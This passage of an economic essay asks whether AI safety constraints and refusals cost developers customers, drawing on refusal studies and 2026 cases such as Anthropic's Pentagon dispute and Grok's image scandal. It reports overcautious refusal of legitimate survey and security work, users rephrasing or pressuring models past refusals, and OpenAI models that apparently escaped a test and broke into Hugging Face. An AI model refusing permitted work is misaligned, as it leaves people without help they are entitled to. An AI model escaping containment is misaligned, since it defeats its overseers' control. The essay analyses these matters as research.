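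The apparent downward trend could reflect differences between the users as well as between the models. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in ordinary traffic and 2.9 in a sample chosen for its risky prompts. Some users also try to get past refusals. Of the users who wrote something after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. With GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank, which made the model try again, often successfully. All these people count as continuing the conversation, so the estimates may understate the loss of satisfied users.

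The estimates also depend on the assumption that nothing besides a prompt's content and risk affected both the refusal and the user's next step. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have had to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, but others were less robust. The method also works poorly for the models that refuse most. Llama 2 refused 68% of its risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

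The logs run from April 2023 to July 2025 and come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. They contain chats, not long tasks that an agent carries out for a business. They also record only whether someone sent another message, not whether anyone cancelled an account. Whether people continue a conversation after a refusal may be a poor guide to whether they keep using the service.

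### How a model says no

The penalty depends partly on how a model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people played someone with an innocent or malicious reason for a question, such as asking how to light a fire without matches for a camping trip or to destroy evidence. Each person rated eight replies that GPT-4o had written in advance. Some answered in full, and others refused in one of several ways. One way was partial compliance, in which the model gives general information, leaves out details someone could act on, and never says that it is refusing.

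| Reply | Frustration (1 to 7) | Willingness to use the chatbot again (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Flat refusal | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Compared with a full answer, partial compliance raised frustration by 1.11 points and a flat refusal by 2.85. If customers respond similarly, a developer could avoid more than half of the added frustration while withholding the same dangerous details. But the participants were role-playing and did not need the answers. Partial compliance may work less well for agents, because a customer who receives a vague plan or an incomplete program may not notice what is missing until it fails, while one who is refused outright at least knows to look elsewhere.

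Developers have made little use of partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models seldom complied partially, and that reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance below other kinds of refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially only 4%. Most of them usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds, the kind of refusal that did worst in Chatbot Arena, although they often softened the refusal by offering or providing a safer alternative.

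Explaining a refusal helps less when refusals are frequent. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate an AI system's replies to 18 questions. The refusals were worded as "unable to answer", with no mention of ethics. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, a short explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

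Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They didn't think a system's other answers were more accurate because it sometimes declined to answer. A developer therefore can't count on refusals to convince users that its model is careful, at least within 15 minutes. But refusals didn't make people less satisfied with the other answers either, which suggests that an occasional refusal does little to lower satisfaction beyond the refused request.

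### Small on average, large for some customers

Suppose a model refuses 1% of conversations, and each refusal lowers the chance that the user continues by 10 percentage points. The average continuation rate then falls by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points, for example from 40% to 39.9%. Even if use fell in proportion and the loss recurred in every generation, s would be only 0.0025, and constrained agents' market share would take almost 880 generations to fall from 90% to 50%. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer weapons filters, the loss would be 0.005 points.

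In the ordinary traffic in Kireyev's data, GPT-4o refused a risky opening prompt in 540 of 14,848 conversations, or 3.6%. At 7.6 points per refusal, this lowered average continuation by about 0.28 points. This estimate leaves out refusals of prompts with no risk score and refusals later in the conversation, but the loss is still small.

Refusal rates vary by topic. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Models trained to follow instructions refused 12.4% of harmless questions, such as how important family is, and 23.9% of sensitive ones on subjects such as religious tolerance and domestic violence. Questions about LGBTQ+ people had the highest refusal rate, 42%. These are legitimate questions that social scientists routinely ask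 the public.

The models often had a useful answer even when they refused to give it. Zahraei and colleagues recorded the probabilities that a model gave to each permitted answer at the moment it refused. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a country's survey average, these hidden answers to sensitive questions scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave openly. The difference is modest, but it suggests that safety training blocked knowledge the models still had, which the researchers call the "alignment veto".

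A polling company that relied on such a model would lose much of its work to refusals, while most other customers would hardly notice them. The company might do better with another constrained model, since GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was 37.6 points for ALLaM, an Arabic-language model. Model size did not predict the gap, so these refusals seem to depend on choices developers make in training.

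Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers who each hold 100 conversations a month, and its model refuses 1% of those conversations, or 1,000 in total. If the refusals are spread evenly, each customer gets one a month and probably nobody leaves. If 20 customers get 50 refusals each, the model refuses half of their conversations and all 20 may leave. A security firm could be one of them, because much of its ordinary work resembles an attack. If all 20 leave, the developer loses 2% of its customers. If those 20 each pay ten times as much as the others, it loses 17% of its revenue (200 ÷ 1,180).

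This kind of loss may happen only once. The 980 customers who stay hardly ever get a refusal, so s falls to nearly zero after the 20 have left. It stays higher only if customers with similar needs keep arriving or the model starts to refuse other kinds of work. Refusals are probably too rare to matter much to most customers, but they may cause a few whose work is close to a forbidden subject to leave. Nobody has published figures on how much revenue those few bring in.

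Developers could use their own records to find out whether refusals drive customers away. For each account, they would need the share of requests the model refused, spending and renewals over at least a year, and some way to tell whether a customer who left had moved to a less constrained product. The records should also separate over-refusals from deliberate refusals, since a developer can eliminate over-refusals without giving up a constraint.

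Accounts with many refusals also differ from other accounts in other ways, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of refusals. Kireyev points out that a randomised test would require a developer to answer risky requests it would normally turn down. This objection is much weaker for over-refusals, where the model turns down harmless requests, so a developer could give a random half of its accounts a filter with fewer false alarms and compare renewals. For deliberate refusals, it could look for accounts that by chance had more refusals than their prompts would predict. But chance plays little part for customers whose requests are refused almost every time, and these customers are the most likely to leave. To measure their response, a developer would have to compare how their spending changed after a change in refusal policy with how spending changed among similar customers whom the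 policy did not affect.

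## Constraints that protect the buyer and constraints that protect other people

A constraint on an agent sometimes benefits the buyer. For example, an agent that asks before deleting a folder may save the buyer's own files. If the agent refuses to write a fraudulent invoice, it protects whoever would have paid the invoice, and the buyer gets no benefit. Buyers therefore have a good reason to pay for an agent that asks before deleting files, but much less reason to pay for one that refuses to write fraudulent invoices.

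Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a sale an externality. Buyers pay for safety they receive themselves, but they tend to underpay for safety that others receive. Let c be the growth that a constraint costs an agent in each generation, b the growth the agent would gain if buyers recognised everything the constraint does for them, and v the fraction of that benefit they actually notice. Then, roughly,

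s = c − vb

Suppose c is 0.05 and b is 0.08. If buyers notice the whole benefit, s is −0.03 and constrained agents spread. If they notice half of it, s is 0.01 and constrained agents slowly decline. When a constraint helps only people other than the buyer, b is zero and s is 0.05, however serious the harm it prevents. Buyers who care about those people may accept some of the disadvantage, but they rarely find out whom a refusal protected.

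### The precedent of heavier cars

A heavy car protects the people inside it in a crash and endangers the people in the other car. In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) measured this danger using police records of collisions in eight US states. For a struck car of a given weight, an extra 1,000 pounds in the striking vehicle raised the risk of a death by 40 to 50%. They estimated the total cost to other people at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of $0.97 per gallon of gasoline. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the risk was higher still when the striking vehicle was a pickup, minivan or SUV.

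The light car is the constrained type here, since its owner gives up some protection and strangers benefit. According to the NBER summary *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, the average US car weighed 4,060 pounds in 1975 and 3,228 pounds in 1980. Rising gasoline prices and new fuel-economy standards probably caused the drop. Gasoline became cheaper in the late 1980s, cars grew heavier again, and by 2005 they had returned to their 1975 weight. Buyers seem to have chosen lighter cars mainly when heavy ones were expensive to run, and concern for other drivers' lives apparently had little influence.

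Heavy cars also make light cars more dangerous to drive, so light cars become less attractive as heavy ones become more common. Similarly, an AI agent that negotiates honestly could face a growing disadvantage as more of its counterparts bluff.

The comparison has limits. People also buy heavy cars for their space and power, so the return to 1975 weights does not measure how much they will pay for their own protection. Buyers can easily see how big a car is, but few can tell how often an agent guesses.

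### Buyers, users and deployers

A constraint often protects someone other than the agent's buyer. When an airline runs a customer-service agent on an AI company's model, the airline is both the buyer and the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The passenger who types a question is the user, and may never learn which model answered. If the agent must tell passengers about every refund they can claim, they benefit at the airline's expense. This constraint therefore affects selection in the same way as one that protects strangers, unless passengers choose their airline partly because its agent is honest.

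Users who pay for themselves may not demand protection either. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), prepared for lawmakers in Virginia, found that some chatbot users have suffered extreme harm and that AI companies have not shown enough commitment to voluntarily confirming safety. Someone who does not expect such harm has no reason to seek a chatbot that prevents it, so v is close to zero even though b may be large.

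The table applies the formula to eight constraints. A positive s means that constrained agents become a smaller share of all agents. The signs are predictions based on who benefits from each constraint and who bears its burden, and nobody has measured them.

| Constraint | Who benefits | Who bears the cost | Predicted sign of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting uncertainty | Buyer and user | User, who gets fewer answers | Negative if buyers notice wrong answers, otherwise positive |
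| Resisting instructions planted in documents | Buyer, and people whose data the agent handles | Developer, who trains and tests the defence | Negative |
| Confirming before deleting or buying | Buyer | User, who has to reply | Negative for rare, expensive actions; positive for frequent, cheap ones |
| Keeping audit logs | Buyer, investigators and people the agent harms | Buyer, who stores the logs and may have to hand them over | Near zero; negative where buyers need records |
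| Accepting shutdown | Buyer and the public | Buyer, if someone stops useful work | Near zero or negative |
| Refusing help with weapons | The public | Developer, and researchers in nearby fields | Slightly positive |
| Refusing fraud on the buyer's behalf | The buyer's intended victims | Dishonest buyers | Positive, but small if few buyers are dishonest |
| Protecting a child whose parent or school pays | Child | Child, who finds the agent less fun | Negative if the adult chooses the agent, positive if the child does |

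An agent that refuses to commit fraud loses at most the buyers who want fraud committed, and probably loses them only once. But the loss could grow if fraud is profitable and the businesses that commit it expand faster than honest ones, because demand for agents that will help them would then grow too.

### What people say they would pay for

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) estimates how much people would pay for some protections. In an experiment, people chose between AI assistant subscriptions whose prices and privacy features varied at random. The researchers divided each feature's estimated effect on people's choices by the effect of one dollar in price. On average, people would pay $11.20 a month to avoid having humans review their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their data out of training.

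These sums are large, but each pays for something that benefits the buyer. Human review, which people would pay most to avoid, is also one way a company can catch users who plan to harm someone else. Its alignment tax includes more than the reviewers' wages, because review also makes the product less attractive. The experiment treats review as a privacy matter, so people might object less if they knew it was meant to catch criminals.

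Accuracy appeals to buyers for the same reason that privacy does. In *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, 533 Australians compared hypothetical AI systems for planning cancer treatment and preferred the more accurate ones.

A reputation for safety may bring in more customers without letting a developer charge more. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something for an AI agent, but among those willing to pay, trust had no clear effect on the amount. More customers would be enough to make s negative, since s depends on growth, not price. But the survey measured people's general attitude to AI, which may have little to do with how safe a particular agent is.

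People also consistently overstate what they would pay when the choice is hypothetical, according to the plan for *FCA Public*, an experiment on preferences about AI. A better test of the externality argument would offer real subscriptions at different prices, with and without a refusal to help with scams, to see whether people pay extra for someone else's safety.

### Guessing, and whether buyers can see it

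An agent that admits it doesn't know something mainly protects the person relying on its answer, so on the externality argument this kind of restraint should spread. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures it with a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

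The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. The market has not converged on models that decline to answer when unsure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

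A model that guesses more can still be better for the buyer if it knows more. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score, correct minus wrong, of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong, a guessing rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly in October and had a guessing rate of 11%, so it got about 4.6% wrong (0.11 × 42). Fable is the better choice, by 67 points to 53, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, but Carbon is better, by 35 to 19, if a wrong answer does five times as much harm. The two break even at about 2.8 times as much harm, so a quiz writer could sensibly choose Fable and a pharmacist could sensibly choose Carbon.

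A model can also become more restrained without losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If c is that close to zero, even buyers who notice only a little of the benefit should favour the more restrained model. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than its predecessor, and Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more than Argon. Both newer models were better overall, so developers may lose little from some extra guessing.

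One reason may be that buyers hardly see it. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on this test at 10% of its overall Intelligence Index and restraint at 5%. If the index counts the rate directly, cutting GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate from 59% to 4% would add about 2.75 points (55 × 0.05), roughly half of what the model gained over its predecessor. The technology press does report on guessing. The headline of Martindale's (2026) *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was lower.

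In daily use, a buyer has to know the right answer to notice a wrong one. Suppose a wrong guess costs a company $20, while an honest "I don't know" costs it $3 of an employee's time. Admitting ignorance saves $17 each time, but a company that traces less than 15% of its losses from wrong guesses back to the agent will conclude that the guessing agent is cheaper (0.15 × $20 = $3). A law firm that checks every citation will easily catch more than 15% of the errors, but a student writing an essay the night before it is due probably won't.

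In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer assumes that people are mostly poorly informed about trustworthiness when they choose an AI product, and tests a traffic-light label as a remedy. Tougher tests could similarly inform business buyers. For example, Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit for a document with a serious invented claim, however good the rest is.

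### Security safeguards that block defenders

Limits on help with hacking protect possible victims, most of whom the buyer doesn't know. They mainly hinder security teams, whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

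The security researcher David Bianco calls this kind of obstruction a "safety penalty". In *The safety penalty* (2026), written for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, he argues that the penalty falls on defenders, while attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse them. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback. Hugging Face also recommends having a model ready to run in-house, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

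In the October version of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight models scored 32, against 58 for the leader. These scores cast doubt on Bianco's view that open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap that once made refusals worth tolerating. A security team that switches from a constrained model to an open-weight one may therefore lose more in capability than it gains from fewer refusals, although that depends on the task and the gap may not last.

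Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured the penalty with 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%, counting evasive or vague answers as refusals. A team using Claude would have got help with about 14% fewer requests than one using Llama (80.5 ÷ 93.4 = 0.86). Across the three models, the refusal rate ranged from zero for log analysis to 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attack. The models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

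Saying that the work was authorised made the models refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, and 13.7% of the same requests after Campbell and colleagues removed it. An attacker can type "I'm on the blue team" as easily as a defender can, so the statement is weak evidence of who is asking. To tell them apart, a developer needs evidence that is harder to fake.

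Developers now collect that evidence before the conversation starts. OpenAI introduced its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work than the standard model (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits verified users from stealing data or creating malware.

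Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals. Red Team Access allows authorised break-in tests, for up to 75 people per organisation. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government.

Verification improves targeting, in the sense of Lo and Zhao's model, because it lets a developer lift the penalty from defenders and keep it on most attackers. But defenders have to do paperwork to avoid the refusals. Individuals need a government-issued photo ID, organisations have to meet security requirements, and Anthropic generally keeps participants' data to check for misuse. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the latter.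 That demand suggests the safeguards were blocking a lot of work that customers valued.

For small customers, the paperwork can be a bigger burden than the refusals. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer describes how Claude found a security flaw in their own product before the safeguards stopped the work. The developer objected to the ID check, the wait and the data retention, and finished the job with GLM 5.3 instead. Anthropic says on its page that everyday secure development doesn't require verification, but concedes that some permitted work still gets blocked. One application can cover hundreds of employees at a bank, but this developer would have gone through it for a single repair. Neither AI company has published how many customers enrolled, gave up or switched to an open-weight model, so the effect on s is unknown.

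### Constraints that protect both at once

Some constraints protect both buyers and strangers. An email agent that ignores instructions hidden in a message protects its owner's files and the contacts an attacker would have targeted next. A log that helps a company find out why its agent paid an invoice twice can also help an investigator trace a fraud. In such cases, the benefit to buyers can help spread a protection for other people that would be selected against on its own. If the part that buyers want has an s of −0.03 and the part that protects strangers has an s of 0.01, the package has an s of about −0.02 and should spread.

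Bundling constraints that protect other people with qualities buyers want works only if rivals can't sell those qualities alone. Security refusals are evidently separable, since OpenAI and Anthropic already loosen them for verified customers while keeping the model's other qualities. Resistance to planted instructions is harder to separate, because an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden command endangers its owner even when the intended victim is someone else. Logs are partly separable, because a company can keep the records it needs for repairs and delete the ones that could incriminate it.

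A package can also survive because removing part of it damages the agent. In the example above, a rival would gain 0.01 by dropping the protection for strangers. If dropping it also made the agent less reliable, and that lost the rival 0.02, the rival would do better to keep it. This risk applies mainly to people who modify a finished model, as Yoon and colleagues did with Gemma 3, and much less to a developer that trains its own.

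## What happened when developers kept or dropped a constraint

Several developers had to decide in 2026 whether to keep a constraint that had become expensive. These cases are natural experiments, because outside events changed one company's situation in ways a researcher could not arrange. They are poor experiments, since much else changed in the same months, but they involve real contracts and customers.

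### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits mainly protect people other than the buyer, and the Pentagon objected to them.

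Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the dates from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and two days later Anthropic refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that Anthropic said the government had historically reserved for US adversaries. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using them.

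By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune. If Claude's share of that work had fallen from 90% to 30%, for example, its odds of being used would have fallen from 9 to 0.43, a selection coefficient of 0.95 over one generation. But this reflects an order from leadership more than the preferences of the people doing the work. The judge in one of the resulting lawsuits noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The replacement models presumably had their own refusals and safeguards, so the figure applies to two limits on use, not to safety constraints in general.

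The direct loss was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Sacra, which tracks private companies' finances, estimates that revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Even if Anthropic had lost the entire $200 million in those nine months, the loss would have been 0.6% of its $33.2 billion in revenue. This gives an s of about 0.006 relative to an otherwise identical developer that kept the contract, and s would fall to roughly zero once the contract was gone. The same $200 million was 4.4% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so the loss became smaller relative to revenue as the company grew. A small developer with one dominant customer might not have survived the same decision.

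Anthropic could have lost more than the contract if the designation had driven away other customers. In March, Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Anthropic later warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections. Companies list such risks in a prospectus whether or not they have occurred, so the warning is not evidence that any customers left.

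Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI and customers' concerns about data retention, and mentions claims that demand is seasonal. None of these explanations involves the Pentagon. According to Semafor, the government also imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's most powerful models in June, after Anthropic dismissed White House concerns that users could get around the guardrails on its Fable 5 model. Within four months, the government had penalised Anthropic for keeping one constraint and acted against it over the weakness of another.

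The courts disagreed about what the designation was for. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one version unlawful, finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, Fortune reported. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second version, based on a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse argues that it probably will (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

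The disagreement affects the estimate of s. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic largely for speaking out, and a quieter developer with the same limits might have lost the contract but avoided the designation. If the appeals court is right, the problem was that the supplier could restrict the product after selling it. That concern applies to any developer that keeps control of its model's safeguards, and a buyer with the same concern will prefer a model it can run and modify itself.

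The dispute may also have helped Anthropic. Semafor reported that most of Anthropic's conflicts with the White House, including this one, strengthened its reputation with the engineers it wanted to hire. If better recruits build better models, the company may later recover some of the lost sales, but no published figure measures how much.

### The promise to pause

On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also loosened a constraint on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models without safeguards that kept those risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic will do regardless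 of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its announcement, Anthropic added that its tests were often too ambiguous to persuade others of a danger, that governments had been slow to act on safety, and that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft "currently not possible".

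Anthropic's reasoning here is close to the decline argument, and the company acted on it. But it was responding to a forecast. It wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and in the announcement that its existing safeguards had come "at reasonable costs". A developer can therefore drop a promise before losing any customers over it.

The policy change did not make the existing product less constrained. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including the filters against weapons-related requests, and promised to maintain them. The change affects future models. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear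 lead.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, so they were less worried than others about losing the promise. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

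Still, a broken promise makes later promises less believable. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told a reporter in an article the institute republished that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. If she is right, the promise had brought in some business, and Anthropic must have decided it no longer needed the promise.

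The Pentagon's demands probably explain little of this change. ArcaMax reported that the revision coincided with the ultimatum, but completely rewriting a 19-page policy takes longer than a day. Anthropic also rejected the Pentagon's terms two days later. It had given up a promise about future models but kept a limit on current ones, even though that limit was already losing it a contract.

### Constraints that depend on what rivals do

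An appendix to the new policy describes when Anthropic will still delay a model. It will do so if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models. It will also do so if every competitor that has such models, or will soon have them, can make a strong case that its risks are under control and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that is no more expensive to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

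The second commitment is fragile because it depends on all competitors having strong safeguards. Suppose each competitor has a 90% chance of having them, independently of the others. With four competitors, the condition holds 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and with eight, 43% of the time. The commitment works like frequency-dependent selection, except that a single competitor without strong safeguards can release Anthropic from it, however common constrained developers are.

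OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025 in its Preparedness Framework, which plays the same role as Anthropic's policy. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause doesn't change any product until OpenAI uses it, but if several developers have such clauses, one release can lead all of them to loosen their constraints.

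Companies copy each other's safety policies, so they may copy weaker versions too. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023. They worry that some will use Anthropic's revision of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the regular public risk reports that Anthropic introduced with it.

### The release pause of November 2026

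Anthropic paused nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. On 30 November it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the decision in an essay that also proposed principles for AI legislation. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own.

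*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. According to the decline argument, investors will punish a developer for delay, so the rise is some evidence against it. But the shares had been trading only since November, and investors may have taken the announcement as a sign that the unreleased models were very powerful or that legislation would soon slow every developer. Share prices also reflect expected profits rather than how many agents people are using.

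Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October, or growth of about 7.2% a month. By a rough calculation, if a month's pause stopped that growth while an equally fast rival kept growing, Anthropic's odds against that rival would fall by about 6.7%. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling its existing models during a pause. The loss would recur only if Anthropic paused in each generation and its rivals did not. Mowshowitz noted two days after the announcement that OpenAI also wanted to slow the pace, and a pause by both would remove most of Anthropic's disadvantage against OpenAI.

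### Grok's looser limits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, treated looser limits as a selling point. Its Grok models offered a "spicy" mode for sexual images from August 2025. Around the end of that year, people on Musk's social network X began using Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. X restricted image generation there to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Less than a week later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs on X to put real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block some other images in countries where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia had by then blocked Grok temporarily, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened one later that month.

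In this case, the pressure was on the product and favoured a constraint. The constraint protects strangers, so customers had little reason to demand it, and the first response left the feature available to paying users. Governments and an angry public could apply pressure instead because the images appeared publicly under Grok's name and the victims could recognise themselves. In Lo and Zhao's terms, targeting was nearly perfect. An agent that helps someone plan a fraud in a private conversation leaves no such public evidence.

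The scandal did not stop xAI from raising money. On 6 January, while the images were spreading, it announced $20 billion of new investment, and SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought it the following month. The investors had probably made their decisions before the scandal, and many invested because of Musk or xAI's data centres. Neither deal shows whether Grok gained more users from looser limits than it lost from the scandal.

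### American companies and Chinese models

The Republican chairs of two US House committees complained in a November 2026 report that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, The Record reported. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to the report, companies choose these models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise.

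This is weak evidence that buyers are avoiding safety limits. Suppose a job costs $10 with a closed model and $2 with an open-weight one, and safeguards account for 0.8% of the closed model's price, in line with the rough estimate for Anthropic's newer filters. Removing the safeguards would reduce the $8 difference by only 8 cents, so almost all buyers who switched for the price would still have switched. "Easy to customise" is more ambiguous, because it could mean training a model on company data or removing its refusals. Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 is better evidence, since its staff named refusals as the reason, but it is a single case and happened during an emergency.

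The trend could still lower the share of constrained agents for reasons unrelated to the alignment tax. A company that downloads a model because of its price can also remove the model's safeguards, and it may later do so for a minor convenience.

### Whether any case gives a value of s

None of these cases yields a usable estimate. The figure of 0.006 for the Pentagon contract is the closest, but it leaves out lost sales to contractors and other agencies, as well as any gain in recruits or customers. The pressure also acted in different places, so each case needs a different comparison:

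| Case | Where the pressure acted | What happened to the constraint | Comparison that could isolate the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on military use | Sales of the product | Anthropic kept it | Defence contractors and similar firms without Pentagon work |
| Promise to pause | Developer's policy | Anthropic dropped it but kept existing safeguards | Safeguards and launch delays for similarly risky models before and after |
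| November release pause | Policy and product | Anthropic added it | Anthropic's growth against rivals that kept releasing models |
| Grok's images | Product | X tightened it after the scandal | Grok's use in countries with and without the new blocks |
| Chinese open-weight models | Buyers' choice of product | No particular constraint changed | The same model with and without refusals, at the same price |

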